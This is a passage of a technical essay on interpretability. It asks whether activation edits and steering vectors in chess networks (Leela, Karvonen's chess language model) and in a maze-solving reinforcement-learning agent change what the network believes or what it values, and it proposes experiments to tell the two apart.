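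Successful steering can't show whether a safety bias reflects how much the network favours safe outcomes or how often safe moves were correct in training. Suppose look-ahead adds 2 to the log odds of a sacrifice over a quiet move, and the safety bias subtracts 3. The total is −1, which gives the sacrifice a probability of 27%. Halving the bias raises the total to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. The calculation is the same under either interpretation, so the edit would have the same effect.

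Further training also doesn't show whether the override is a mistaken habit or a competing preference, because training for wins would weaken both. Miłosz and colleagues conjecture that training on the results of games corrects the override, and in most of the puzzles that their network newly solved, the winning move had previously ranked second or third. They also trained a version on puzzles alone, which solved 96.8% of them but lost 258 rating points in ordinary play. That loss is a reason not to assume that caution is a defect, though training on puzzles could have changed much more than the network's caution.

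The steering edit comes closer to a value edit than anything else in the chess experiments. Unlike the patches, a single steering direction, calculated from ordinary games and applied to all 64 squares, works across thousands of puzzles. Some evidence also suggests that steering leaves earlier calculations intact. When Sandmann and colleagues steered at an early layer using the exposure of the opponent's king, they recovered 240 forgotten puzzles. In those puzzles, the provisional choices stayed close to the originals until late in the network, and about three quarters of the gain came in the last layer.

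The edit might still have changed the network's beliefs. The network would make bolder moves if it gave threats less weight or if it detected fewer of them. Sandmann and colleagues measured preferences from move probabilities and did not probe for threats, so their results don't distinguish between these explanations.

A better test would edit the activations so that the value output forecasts a win in the forgotten position itself, and check whether the policy output switches to the sacrifice. If it did, the network's caution was probably a substitute for winning chances it had failed to detect. If Leela kept choosing the quiet move, a second preference would be more plausible. However, the two outputs have separate final stages, so the edit could change the forecast without the information reaching the policy output. For now, habit is the better explanation, but mainly because it assumes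 less.

### A language model that estimates the players' skill

Leela learned from searches for winning moves, whereas a model trained on human games learns to imitate players who range from weak to strong. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained language models on 16 million games from Lichess. The models receive each game as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without the rules or the players' ratings, and learn to predict the next character.

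Linear probes can read the board from these models, much as they can from Othello-GPT. Karvonen also trained a probe to tell whether the player with the white pieces was rated below 1550 or above 2050, using activations between turns 25 and 35. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger model, compared with 69.3% for a model with random weights. Estimating skill helps with prediction because a beginner and an expert often play different moves in the same position.

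To change the estimate, Karvonen computed a steering vector by averaging the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracting the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. Adding this vector should make the model predict as if the players were stronger, and subtracting it should make it predict as if they were weaker. Each version of the larger model then played 5,000 games against the lowest level of Stockfish, either from the normal starting position or after 20 random moves. The table shows the win rates, counting a draw as half a win.

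| Start of the game | No edit | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal position | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

These are the best results from several settings that Karvonen tried, and he kept the edits small enough that over 98% of moves stayed legal. Like the cheese vector, the skill vector could include more than skill, but a vector taken from the skill probe worked nearly as well, raising the win rate after random moves to 42.2%.

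The games with random openings show why this is a prediction about the players. A player who wanted to win would still try to play well after 20 poor opening moves, but a model predicting moves should produce more poor ones, because people who open with poor moves usually go on to play more of them. Karvonen ran the skill probe on 4,000 games with random openings, and it classified 99.4% of them as played by weak players. Adding the vector then restored much of the model's lost strength. The model evidently could have played better moves, but they poorly matched the players it seemed to be imitating.

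### When a description works like a setting

Suppose strong players find the winning move in some position 80% of the time and weak players 20% of the time. A good predictor combines them:

*P*(winning move) = *P*(strong) × 0.8 + *P*(weak) × 0.2.

If the predictor gives the player a 10% chance of being strong, the winning move gets a probability of 0.26. Raising that estimate to 90% increases the move's probability to 0.74. The edit changes only the estimate of the player's strength, but if the model's predicted moves are used to play a real game, the resulting opponent tries harder to win, or is at least more successful at it.

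The estimate concerns ability, not desire, since weak players usually want to win too. Armstrong and Mindermann's scheme would place it in the planner and leave the reward unchanged. Subtracting the vector seems to produce a poor player, but the lower win rates could also come from a player who is trying to lose. One could check with positions that offer an obvious checkmate, which a weak player would often take and a player who wanted to lose would never take.

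Human-move predictors can also take skill as an explicit input. Monroe and colleagues trained one called Maia-3, which receives both players' ratings along with the position. During training, the ratings describe the people who played the recorded game, but someone who later plays against Maia-3 can use its rating to set the difficulty. Karvonen's model has to infer the rating from the moves, but researchers can also set it by editing the model's activations.

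This makes belief edits harder to distinguish from value edits. If we regard Karvonen's model as a predictor, the skill edit looks like a belief edit, because the model's training still favours accurate predictions. If we regard it as a player, the skill edit looks like a value edit, because it changes how strongly the model's moves tend towards winning without changing the position on the board. The activations are the same in both descriptions, but in the first someone compares the model's output with a recorded game, and in the second someone plays it as a move.

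This edit changed the model's information about the players, who are part of the world it predicts. A researcher who checked only the board could mistake it for a value edit, as with the edit that switched the rules in Othello, because the high rate of legal moves suggests that the model still represents the position fairly well.

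## The maze agent: the channels that follow the cheese

The maze agent learned from reward and its outputs are its own steps, so an edit that changes its route can't be changing its estimate of a player it is predicting, as an edit to Karvonen's chess models could. The edit could still be changing the agent's belief about where the cheese is.

### How the network receives the maze

Langosco and colleagues trained the agent, a network with 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters (the weights that training adjusts). It has no memory, so it chooses each move using only the current 64 × 64 image of the maze. A convolutional layer computes each cell of its output from a small patch of the previous layer, so information about the cheese spreads only a short way across the grid at each layer. Only the final layers combine information from the whole grid.

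There are 15 versions of the agent, each trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated mazes. In version *n*, the cheese was somewhere in the top-right *n* × *n* squares during training, and Mini and colleagues mostly studied version five. When the training cheese was always in the corner square, the agent later ignored cheese elsewhere and walked to the corner. Alexander Turner, who supervised the maze study, points out that this habit would have done worse in version five's training. After reaching the top-right region, the agent would still have had to find the cheese there. Registering the cheese's location would therefore have helped the network during training, at least near that corner.

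The researchers then tested the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. The agent always starts at the bottom left, and the mazes have no loops, so there is only one shortest path to any square. In many mazes, the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner are the same at first and then split. The agent's choice at the square where they split, called the decision square, shows which of the two it is heading for.

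### Eleven channels picked by eye

Peli Grietzer, one of the researchers, found the first channel while looking through those that changed when there was cheese in the maze. It was channel 55, about halfway through the network, and its activations were positive where the cheese was and negative elsewhere. As Mini and colleagues describe in the blog post that first announced the results, Grietzer set the whole channel to zero in dozens of mazes. This slightly but reliably weakened the pull of the cheese, and he noticed no other effect.

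The team then moved the cheese around and watched the other channels at that layer. The activations of 11 of the 128 channels, including channel 55, visibly followed the cheese.

Picking channels by eye works when the cheese shows up as a bright spot. It would miss a cheese location that the network encoded weakly across many channels. It also can't show that a channel carries only the cheese's location, so the team then swapped activations between mazes.

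### Swapping in activations from another maze

If the eleven channels carry only the cheese's location, replacing their activations with those from another maze should redirect the agent if the cheese is in a different place in that maze, and have no effect if it is in the same place.

In 200 mazes, Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' activations with activations from another maze and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. It changed in 40% of the mazes when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when the cheese was in the same place. This difference is good evidence that the network uses the channels to locate the cheese. The 11% shows that the channels also affect the choice in some other way, as the researchers acknowledge.

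In a second test, they measured the average change in the agent's action probabilities across every open square of 30 mazes. For comparison, they repeated the test with 11 channels picked at random from the rest. The table also includes two single channels from the blog post, channel 55 and the randomly chosen channel 52.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
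|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |
| Channel 55 alone | 0.18% | 0.31% |
| Channel 52 alone | 0.06% | 0.06% |

These numbers are all small, partly because most squares in a maze offer only one sensible step. If a swap moved 60% of the probability from one action to another at a single junction and changed nothing at the maze's 99 other open squares, the average would be 0.6%. The 40% and 11% figures are more informative because they come from the squares where the agent has a real choice.

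The location of the cheese makes a difference for the eleven channels and not for the random ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But if the eleven channels depended only on that location, the first number in the table would be zero, and it is higher than the figure for random channels. Turner thought the results were a bit weaker than he would have expected if the hypothesis were true. The team thought they had probably selected channels with an unusually large influence on the agent's actions. That can't be the whole explanation, because even a very influential channel would have no effect if it held the same numbers in both mazes. These channels must also depend on something besides the cheese, perhaps the walls.

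Neither test can tell a record of the cheese's location from a setting for the agent's destination, since both would usually follow the cheese.

### Redirecting the agent with one number

Turner suspected that moving the positive activations in channel 55 would move the agent. The team set a single activation in the channel to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on one maze, and kept it there as the agent walked. The agent often went to the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese, although channel 55 and the other ten channels still marked its location. The match is approximate because the channel is a 16 × 16 grid and the largest mazes are 25 × 25, so one cell covers about one and a half squares in each direction.

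Mini and colleagues also replaced the negative values in the rest of channel 55 with a smooth background, which erased the channel's mark for the real cheese. The agent was about as easy to redirect as before, and the real cheese seemed to attract it slightly less. The useful information in channel 55 therefore seems to be mostly in the positive spot rather than the negative values around it. Editing channel 88 had a very similar effect to editing channel 55, whereas editing channel 42 seemed to steer the agent only in certain parts of the maze.

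Redirection often fails, especially for places far from the path between the start and the top-right corner. When a reader asked about two difficult targets, Turner guessed that editing about 11 activations would get the agent to the top left about 50% of the time and to the bottom right about 14%. He said he hadn't run the statistics.

### What the path probability measures

To measure redirection more carefully, Mini and colleagues removed the cheese, aimed an edit at each square in turn, and asked how likely the agent was to walk straight there. If the shortest path takes *t* steps, with action *a*ᵢ at square *s*ᵢ, the normalised path probability is

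*P* = ( π(*a*₀ | *s*₀) × π(*a*₁ | *s*₁) × … × π(*a*ₜ₋₁ | *s*ₜ₋₁) )^(1/*t*),

where π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent takes action *a* at square *s*. The product is the chance of taking every step correctly, and the *t*-th root turns it into a typical probability per step. Without the root, distant squares would score badly just for being distant. An agent that takes each correct step with probability 0.9 has a 35% chance of completing ten steps without a mistake and a 12% chance of completing twenty, but *P* is 0.9 in both cases.

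On 13 × 13 mazes, the average over all open squares was 0.647 when the team edited only channel 55. It rose to 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, using a smaller value (+1.0) in each.

Each path's score is the geometric mean of its step probabilities, so channel 55's average of 0.647 doesn't mean that the agent reaches the target square 65% of the time. Suppose the agent takes three corridor steps with probability 0.95 each and the correct turn at a junction with probability 0.2. The product is about 0.17, and its fourth root is 0.64. This path scores about as well as the average for channel 55, even though the agent takes the wrong turn four times out of five. On longer paths, a single bad junction affects the score even less. Squares on the way to the top-right corner also score fairly well without any edit, because the agent tends to go that way.

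The team therefore compared the edited agent with the unedited one. Editing seven of the eleven channels raised the average path probability at every distance from the top-right path, although the probability was lower for more distant targets. The edits do have an effect, even if 0.647 is hard to interpret by itself.

Placing real cheese at the target, without editing the network, worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network must have other mechanisms for following cheese besides the eleven channels. Choosing channels by eye therefore found an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

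### Motivation or belief?

In the blog post, the team announced that they had changed the network's goals as it ran and had found what they called a "motivational API". An API is an interface through which one program controls another, so the phrase suggests that researchers can write a new goal into these channels. In the paper, the researchers similarly claim that they are, to their knowledge, the first to pinpoint goal representations inside a trained policy network.

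A commenter called catgoddess asked why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation to seek cheese, when it might instead encode the agent's belief about where the cheese is. Catgoddess thought the belief was at least as likely, because channel 55 follows the cheese's location, and moving the cheese should change the agent's belief about that location.

Grietzer replied that the channels aren't interchangeable. Channels 42 and 88 both encode the cheese's location, but each seems to start a computation that makes the agent more likely to pursue cheese under slightly different conditions. He suggested thinking of each channel as a perceptual gate to its computation. This fits shard theory, which the team had set out to test. The theory holds that trained agents contain many small influences on their decisions, each active in different circumstances.

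Turner replied that he uses "cheese-seeking motivation" as shorthand for a part of the network's computation that attracts the agent to a region of the maze that moves with the cheese, if there is any. On this view, changing the agent's representation of the cheese's location is one way of changing its motivation. He added that any motivation will turn out to consist of simple operations that aren't themselves motivational, and that this will feel strange the first few times people see it. Someone looking at any one part will be tempted to say that it only represents where the cheese is and that the real motivation must be somewhere else.

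catgoddess accepted that motivations reduce to simple operations and that a changed belief can redirect the agent. The remaining objection was about control. If an agent is clever enough and makes complicated enough plans, there won't be a reliable way to work out which false belief would produce a general kind of behaviour, such as putting the red balls in the blue basket. Some other part of the agent might allow that kind of control, and catgoddess would call that part its values. The standard example is a utility function, though catgoddess noted that agents trained by reinforcement learning might not have one. Turner answered that he didn't think redirecting an advanced AI in this way was very practical either. He was more interested in how training produces motivations, and in new methods of steering.

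One forecaster had drawn nearly the same distinction before the results were published. Turner's team had asked readers to predict what it would find. One question was whether researchers could change what the agent was trying to do without affecting its general ability to solve mazes. The forecaster gave this about a 12% chance, counting only changes less trivial than "editing where it perceives the cheese". Another question was whether the network would store some influences on its decisions in an obviously interpretable way, such as a positive activation for the place where the agent was trying to go. The forecaster answered 99% if detecting the cheese in an early layer counted, and 15% if the activation had to be among the inputs to the final layer.

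These forecasts show that sceptics didn't invent the belief interpretation afterwards to explain away the edit's success, though the forecasts aren't evidence about the network. The forecaster expected the network to have an easily readable mark for the cheese and didn't regard moving that mark as a change of goal.

### How far the replies succeed

Turner is right that a motivation must consist of parts that aren't motivations. But the same is true of a belief, so we can't use this to decide whether channel 55 belongs to a motivation or a belief. A thermostat has a thermometer and a dial, and both are parts of the mechanism that controls the temperature. You can turn the heating off by holding a hot cup against the thermometer or by turning down the dial, but only the dial sets the target temperature. Turner's definition covers the whole mechanism, so channel 55 falls under it whether it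 is more like the thermometer or more like the dial.

Grietzer's reply makes a testable claim about the network, and there is some evidence for it. Editing channel 42 has a different effect from editing channel 55, and another analysis by the team suggested that later layers use the two channels very differently. But later layers could do this even if both channels only registered the cheese's location. For example, one later computation might depend on whether the cheese is nearby and another on whether it is in the top-right region. The differences between the channels therefore support the view that the network's pursuit of cheese has several parts, but they don't show that the channels themselves do more than register the cheese's location.

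The argument about control is partly about usefulness, but the two kinds of edit also differ in substance. To keep the agent away from cheese in a hundred mazes using channel 55, a researcher would have to pick a decoy location in each maze and hope that the agent prefers it to the real cheese. An edit that made cheese unattractive could be the same in every maze. The dependence on location isn't conclusive by itself, but nothing in the channel 55 experiments resembles an edit that makes cheese unattractive.

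### The channels follow cheese that the agent ignores

The goal-swap test requires the same maze with two different goals, but Mini and colleagues could not set the agent's goal. A rough substitute is to compare mazes where the agent heads for the cheese with mazes where it heads for the top-right corner. A channel that set the agent's destination should mark the cheese in the first kind of maze and the corner in the second. The team picked the eleven channels because they follow the cheese as it moves around the maze, almost certainly including places where the agent would have ignored it. If so, the channels still mark the cheese when the agent walks to the corner, as a record of the cheese's location would.

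This is indirect evidence, because the team didn't report the channels' activations separately for the two kinds of maze. The activations might be weaker when the agent is going to ignore the cheese, which would mean they partly reflect its choice. One could test this by comparing channel 55's peak activation when the agent is at the decision square in mazes where it goes on to reach the cheese and in mazes where it doesn't, with the cheese at similar distances.

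Researchers could also look for these channels in the version of the agent that always found the cheese in the corner square during training, which doesn't pursue cheese elsewhere. If that version had channels that followed the cheese, then following the cheese would clearly be separate from pursuing it. Finding no such channels would be less informative, since that version had little need to register the cheese. Mini and colleagues compared how the different versions behave, but their work on the channels concerns version five.

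### The agent treats a decoy like cheese

When the swapped activations came from a maze with the cheese near the top-right corner, the agent went to where the cheese was in that maze. When they came from a maze with the cheese in the bottom right, it usually went to the top right instead. The agent is also more likely to ignore real cheese that is far from the top-right corner. Mini and colleagues observe that the agent sometimes ignores the single-activation edits too, just as it sometimes ignores cheese.

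If an edit changes the network's belief about where the cheese is, the agent should do whatever it would normally do about cheese at the new location, including nothing. If the edit had instead made that location the agent's goal, it is hard to see why the agent would ignore it in just the places where it ignores cheese. The channels might still set a destination, with later layers reducing its influence when it is far from the corner. But those layers would then determine how much the destination matters, so they would be a better place to look for the network's goals.

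The test in both directions supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. A belief edit can at most make the agent certain that there is cheese at the target, so it shouldn't attract the agent more than real cheese does. Real cheese redirected the agent more successfully on average, even after the team tuned the size of the edits to maximize their success. This evidence is weak because the edits left out mechanisms the team hadn't found, and a goal edit with the same omissions might also fall short.

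A more direct experiment would raise channel 55 at the cheese's location in mazes where the agent ignores visible cheese. If the agent then went for the cheese, the edit would have added something that seeing the cheese doesn't normally provide. That would be some evidence that the edit changed how much the agent values the cheese, although later layers might instead respond to the unusually high activation as if the cheese were closer or easier to see.

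Grietzer's experiment, which set channel 55 to zero, comes closer to passing the transfer test than the redirection does. It weakened the agent's attraction to cheese in dozens of mazes, and he didn't have to choose a new location in each one. This could be because the agent valued cheese less or because the network became slightly worse at detecting it. The second explanation fits better with a small effect, since ten other channels still marked the cheese.

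### What happens after the channels

The survival test requires using a probe on a layer after the edit to decode the cheese's location, which Mini and colleagues didn't do. If the decoded location were the decoy, the edit would look like a change of belief. If it were still the cheese's real location while the agent walked to the decoy, that would be much better evidence for a change of goal than anything in the study. The probe might also find cheese in both places, because the single-activation edit doesn't remove the activations that mark the real cheese.

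The network also has a value output, which may be a poor guide to what the policy is heading for. During training, this output estimated how much reward was still to come, and the training method used the estimates to improve the policy. If an edit raised the estimate as the agent approached the decoy, that might suggest the network represented cheese there, but the policy may not head for the place where the estimate is highest. Langosco and colleagues trained a similar agent on CoinRun, a game in which the agent runs to the right to reach a coin beside a wall. When they made the wall passable, the value estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there.

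The team wrote in its blog post that it did not yet deeply understand how the rest of the network uses any of the eleven channels. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), a study of a network that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, lists the maze study among works that find concepts inside a network without analysing the algorithm the network has learned. That description is fair, and the missing analysis matters for the dispute because the algorithm is where the location of the cheese would turn into a reason to go there.

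The blog post's summary of the swapping experiments is close to catgoddess's view. It describes the channels as inputs that affect goal-oriented circuits by passing on where the cheese is. The paper's stronger wording depends partly on an ambiguity, because the paper often uses "the goal" to mean the cheese itself. A channel that tracks the cheese then represents the goal in the same way that a mark on a map represents a destination. The experiments support that claim well, but they don't show that the channels represent a goal in the stricter sense of a state that fixes which outcomes the network favours.

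There may be no such state to find. The mark might be one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations, which both describe the world and direct action. That would fit Turner's refusal to separate belief from motivation. But the agent often registers the cheese and walks past it, so something later in the network must determine whether it goes to the cheese, and that could be fixed in the weights.

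## The maze agent: the cheese vector and the top-right vector

Moving the mark in channel 55 redirected the maze agent but didn't make cheese any less attractive. Mini and colleagues also tried to change how strongly the agent pursues the cheese and the top-right corner, using a steering vector for each. Both vectors edit the whole layer of 32,768 activations, and the researchers describe them as modifying the agent's goals. The evidence suggests that the cheese vector mostly changes what the network registers about the maze, but the top-right vector is harder to interpret.

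### How the cheese vector works

The researchers compute the cheese vector with the agent on its starting square. Let *h*(cheese, *s*) be the layer's activations when the agent is on square *s* and there is cheese in the maze, and *h*(none, *s*) the activations when there is no cheese. The vector is

*v* = *h*(cheese, start) − *h*(none, start).

As the agent walks through the maze, the researchers subtract this same *v* from the layer's activations at every square.

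On the starting square, this is the same as taking the cheese away. The two terms for the maze with cheese cancel and leave *h*(none, start). On other squares the terms may not cancel, because the agent's own position also affects the activations. Suppose the layer has only two activations, with these values:

| Agent's position | With cheese | Without cheese | With cheese, after subtracting *v* |
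|---|---|---|---|
| Starting square | (5, 2) | (1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Near the cheese | (6, 3) | (1, 1) | (2, 3) |

Here *v* is (5, 2) − (1, 2) = (4, 0). Subtracting it on the starting square gives exactly the activations for a maze without cheese. Near the cheese, subtracting it gives (2, 3) instead of the cheese-free value of (1, 1), so the later layers receive activations that don't match the maze with or without cheese.

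In their blog post, Mini and colleagues use this point to answer the worry that the edit trivially removes the cheese. Their answer is fair, since the agent usually has to choose between the cheese and the corner some way from the start. But when the agent is on the starting square, the later layers have no information that there is cheese, because they all work from the edited activations. The subtraction therefore can't be a pure value edit on that square.

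### Results in 100 mazes

The researchers tested the vector in 100 mazes by measuring the agent's probability of stepping towards the cheese at the decision square. Subtracting the vector lowered the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03, and the probability rose noticeably in only one maze, by 0.005. The probability of stepping towards the top-right corner rose substantially, while the probability of doing anything else, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed.

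A large edit could have this effect by damaging the network. To check, the team added random numbers of about the same size as those in the cheese vector. This made the agent's movements somewhat incoherent, but when the team subtracted the cheese vector, the agent could still walk to the top-right region. The effect of an edit therefore depends on its direction as well as its size.

Adding the vector had almost no effect, even though half of the mazes started at or below the median of 0.81, which left room for an increase. The researchers also tried strengths other than +1 and −1, which made no appreciable difference.

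Turner later tried the subtraction on the other fourteen versions of the agent. He had predicted, with 80% confidence, that it would clearly work on at least seven of them. It worked on essentially all of the versions that go out of their way for cheese. The version trained with cheese always in the corner square never goes out of its way for cheese, so the subtraction had nothing to weaken. The version trained with cheese in a two-by-two region rarely does, so its result was ambiguous.

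### Why adding the vector does nothing

The team first thought that the vector contained a general motivation to seek cheese. If so, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more. Grietzer then proposed that the vector changes the network's ability to detect cheese at one place in the image. Subtracting it would blind the network to cheese there, and adding it would only strengthen an already clear signal. Mini and colleagues point out that Hilton and colleagues had already used small changes to a network to blind an agent to particular objects in the game CoinRun.

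Grietzer's proposal fits the result of the upward test, in which adding the vector didn't send the agent to the cheese. In some of the 100 mazes, the agent would presumably choose the corner even when certain of the cheese, so only a higher value for the cheese could change its choice.

This result is weak evidence by itself, because the later layers might not respond to a doubled value signal either. But in the version trained with a six-by-six region, Turner found that adding the vector did increase cheese-seeking in one maze. If that network's normal signal for cheese was too weak to have its full effect, the edit may have made the cheese easier to detect. It may instead have increased the value of cheese, and one maze isn't enough to decide between these explanations.

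### Moving the cheese

The game generates each maze from a number called a seed, which the researchers use to name the maze. If Grietzer is right, a vector from one maze should work in another maze that has cheese in the same place, even if the walls are different. The cheese vector from seed 0 does make the agent ignore the cheese in seed 795, where the cheese is in the same position, but it has no effect in seed 3.

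Mini and colleagues report in their appendix that a vector transfers only if the cheese is within about two tiles of its original place. They judged this from examples, without a systematic count. The distance makes sense if the vector cancels the cheese's mark on a map. Moving the cheese two tiles moves its mark in a channel by only about 1.3 cells, so the vector would still overlap with much of the mark.

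The cheese vector therefore fails the transfer test, as an edit to the network's information about one place should.

The edit stops working when the cheese moves a few tiles, which the agent's general tendency to prefer cheese near the corner wouldn't explain. The agent could have a separate desire for cheese at each location, with the vector removing one of them, but the network would then need a map of desires almost as detailed as its map of the cheese.

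It is hard to see why training would have produced such a map. The cheese in seed 0 is on the left side of the maze, where this agent never found cheese during training, so it had no chance to learn a special desire for cheese there. Its ability to detect cheese there is much easier to explain. A convolutional layer applies the same weights across the whole image, so a network that learns to detect cheese in one region can often detect it in others.

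More plausibly, the mark both registers the cheese and attracts the agent, like one of Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations. Erasing the mark would then remove both the information and the attraction, and the vector would still work only near its original place. This would explain the transfer results as well as Grietzer's proposal does, but the agent wouldn't have a desire for cheese that researchers could edit separately from its information about the maze.

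### Comparing the edit with hidden cheese

The appendix also compares the edited network with an unedited network in the same maze without cheese. The two behave almost identically at every square in seeds 0 and 12, but they differ in a few mazes, such as seed 7. The researchers conclude that the vector probably removes the agent's ability to detect cheese at a location, but that this explanation is only approximate.

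The match in seeds 0 and 12 is weak evidence that the edit stopped the agent from seeing the cheese. If the edit had left the network's information about the cheese intact but reduced the cheese's value to zero, the agent would have had no reason to visit the cheese and would probably have taken the same route as in a maze without any.

The case for a belief edit therefore depends more on the other evidence. On the starting square, the subtraction certainly removes the network's information about the cheese, and in other mazes it works only near one location. The matching behaviour also shows that the edit has few side effects, at least in those mazes.

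### What could explain the mismatches

A short calculation shows where the differences in mazes like seed 7 come from. Let *v*(*s*) be the cheese vector that the researchers would get if they computed it with the agent on square *s*. After the edit, the activations differ from those in a maze without cheese by

*h*(cheese, *s*) − *v*(start) − *h*(none, *s*) = *v*(*s*) − *v*(start).

In the numerical example, this difference is (5, 2) − (4, 0) = (1, 2) near the cheese. If the cheese affected the layer the same way wherever the agent stood, the difference would always be zero, and subtracting the vector would be exactly the same as hiding the cheese. Every mismatch therefore occurs because the cheese's effect on this layer depends on the agent's position.

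That dependence could be a by-product of how the network processes images. Each activation combines information from a patch of the image, and when the agent is near the cheese, the same patch can contain both. The network may respond differently to the two together than to each alone, even if it has not yet started computing where to go.

Alternatively, the layer may already compute something about how the agent relates to the cheese, such as the distance between them. This would be a step towards a decision, and the network presumably needs such information if it weighs the cheese against the corner anywhere. A mismatch would then mean that the edit had disturbed more than the record of the cheese's location.

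A commenter on the blog post by Mini and colleagues suggested a way to find the layer where the agent has started to plan its moves. Subtracting a cheese vector from the pixels of the input image would erase the cheese. The commenter expected subtraction to have the same effect in later layers as long as the network was mostly decoding the image, and to stop working once planning had started.

The commenter's idea is a good one for an experiment, although subtracting the vector could also fail because nearby objects get mixed together before any planning begins. The team subtracted the vector at every available layer, but Turner says this was to find a layer where the result looked interesting. To test the commenter's idea, researchers would have to measure at each layer how much the edited agent's behaviour differs from its behaviour without cheese, and compare squares near the cheese with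 squares far from it. If the mismatches appeared only when the agent and the cheese were close together in the image, overlapping patches would be the likelier explanation. If they depended on the walking distance between the two, the network would probably be computing something more useful for choosing a route.

### Building a vector for the corner

The top-right corner is a better case for studying goals than the cheese, because no object marks it. The agent often goes there when no cheese is nearby, and researchers can't stop it by deleting an object from the image. They also can't make a vector for the corner by comparing a maze that has a top-right corner with a maze that doesn't.

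Turner found another comparison with the help of an observation by Grietzer. In many mazes, walls block the corner itself, and the agent can get only fairly close to it. Grietzer noticed that the agent has a stronger tendency to go to the top right when it can get closer to the absolute corner. Turner therefore made an altered copy of a maze with an open path to the corner. He ran the network on both mazes, with the agent at the start and the cheese unchanged, and used the difference:

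*t* = *h*(maze with a path to the corner) − *h*(original maze).

He had previously failed to find a working vector for anything except cheese, and he gave this method a 30% chance of working on the first attempt. It worked. In the maze for seed 0, for example, the unedited agent tends to get stuck in a dead end below the top-right corner, but with the vector added, it goes up to the corner region.

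The vector's effect isn't proportional to its strength. In seed 0, adding half the vector changed the agent's behaviour slightly and adding all of it had a strong effect, but adding five times as much made little further difference. At twenty times the original strength, the agent became much more likely to go down or left. The vector usually had less effect in smaller mazes, and in one of them it had none.

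In the 100 test mazes, Mini and colleagues found that adding the top-right vector made the agent more likely to step towards that corner at the decision square. Subtracting it didn't make this less likely, which surprised them.

### Two descriptions of the subtraction

The paper describes the top-right vector in two incompatible ways. The formula in the main text subtracts the altered maze from the original, and removes the cheese from the altered maze only. The appendix subtracts the original maze from the altered one. Turner's forum post fits the appendix better because it lists the altered maze first and says the cheese stays the same, although it doesn't write out the order of subtraction.

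The results also favour the appendix. If *v* is the cheese vector and *t* is the top-right vector for a maze without cheese, the main text's formula gives

*h*(original, cheese) − *h*(altered, none) = *v* − *t*.

Adding the vector from this formula would mean adding the cheese vector and subtracting the top-right vector, and neither edit has much effect. Subtracting it would mean subtracting the cheese vector and adding the top-right vector, which both have strong effects. If the formula were right, subtraction should work and addition shouldn't. Mini and colleagues report the opposite, so the formula in the main text is probably a mistake.

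### A stronger attraction or an imaginary path?

According to a hypothesis in the appendix, the network tracks the "priority" of going to the top-right corner, and adding the top-right vector raises this priority. If so, adding the vector would be a value edit, or close to one.

However, the two mazes used to compute the vector differ in their walls, so the most direct effect of adding it could be to make the network register a path that isn't there. An agent that already favours going up and to the right would be more likely to go that way if it registered an open path to the corner, even if its preferences stayed the same.

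Turner mentions that the corner has to be reachable, so an isolated empty square there isn't enough. The contrast therefore seems to depend on a route to the corner and not just on the corner's appearance. This is compatible with a priority that rises when the corner becomes reachable, but reachability is also a fact about the maze.

The belief interpretation also explains why each vector works in only one direction:

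| Edit | What the unedited network presumably registers | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract the cheese vector | Cheese at that place | The agent mostly ignores the cheese |
| Add the cheese vector | Cheese at that place | Almost none |
| Add the top-right vector | No path to the absolute corner | The agent is more attracted to the corner |
| Subtract the top-right vector | No path to the absolute corner | Almost none |

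If the network already registers cheese, adding more of that signal gives it no new information. Similarly, subtraction can't remove a path to the corner if the network doesn't register one. But a general priority for the corner should be easier to lower, because the unedited agent clearly tends to go there.

This argument isn't conclusive, because many of the network's calculations replace negative numbers with zero, so a priority signal that was already low might not be able to fall further. A better test would use mazes that already have an open path to the corner. Adding the vector there should do little if it only makes the network register a path, but if it raises a priority, it should still attract the agent more strongly, at least in mazes where the agent would otherwise choose the cheese. Subtracting the vector is less informative, since both explanations predict a weaker attraction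 when a real path exists.

### Does the top-right vector transfer?

Unlike the cheese vector, the top-right vector often works in other mazes. Turner took the vector from seed 0 and used it successfully in seed 2. In seed 28, the same vector made the agent go up and then right, though not quite to the corner. This is better evidence for a general preference than anything in the cheese experiments, because he didn't have to make a new vector for each maze.

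But the comparison with the cheese vector isn't entirely fair, because the cheese can be almost anywhere, whereas the top-right corner is in the same part of the image in every maze of the same size. A vector that falsely marks a path in that part of the image would transfer between such mazes without containing any general preference for corners. The cheese vector also transfers between mazes when the cheese stays in the same place.

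In a harder test, Turner took a vector from a small maze and added it in a larger one. The agent walked competently to the middle of the larger maze, which a general desire to reach the top-right corner shouldn't make it do. The game pads the image around small mazes, so the small maze's corner may have been near the middle of the image. If so, the vector attracted the agent to that position in the image rather than to the larger maze's corner.

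This is only one example, and Turner didn't explain it. The position of the small maze's corner would be easy to check, and repeating the test with vectors from mazes of several sizes would show whether the agent's destination moves with that corner. A preference for a fixed place in the image would still be a preference of some sort, but it would be much narrower than the goal of reaching the top-right corner and hard to distinguish from an imaginary path to that place.

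### Combining the vectors

The researchers could also add the top-right vector and subtract the cheese vector in the same forward pass. The agent then ignored the cheese and went to the corner, as if each edit had worked separately. Mini and colleagues hadn't expected this, because the network never learned to handle either edit, let alone both. In their appendix, they claim only that the vectors *sometimes* don't interfere with each other.

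Turner describes this as mixing and matching the network's goals. The two changes in behaviour do combine, but two changes to the network's information about the maze could combine just as well. A missing piece of cheese and an imaginary path to the corner will often be in different parts of the image, and the network processes distant parts mostly separately until its final layers. Combining the edits successfully is evidence that they affect fairly independent parts of the computation, which may or may not be goals.

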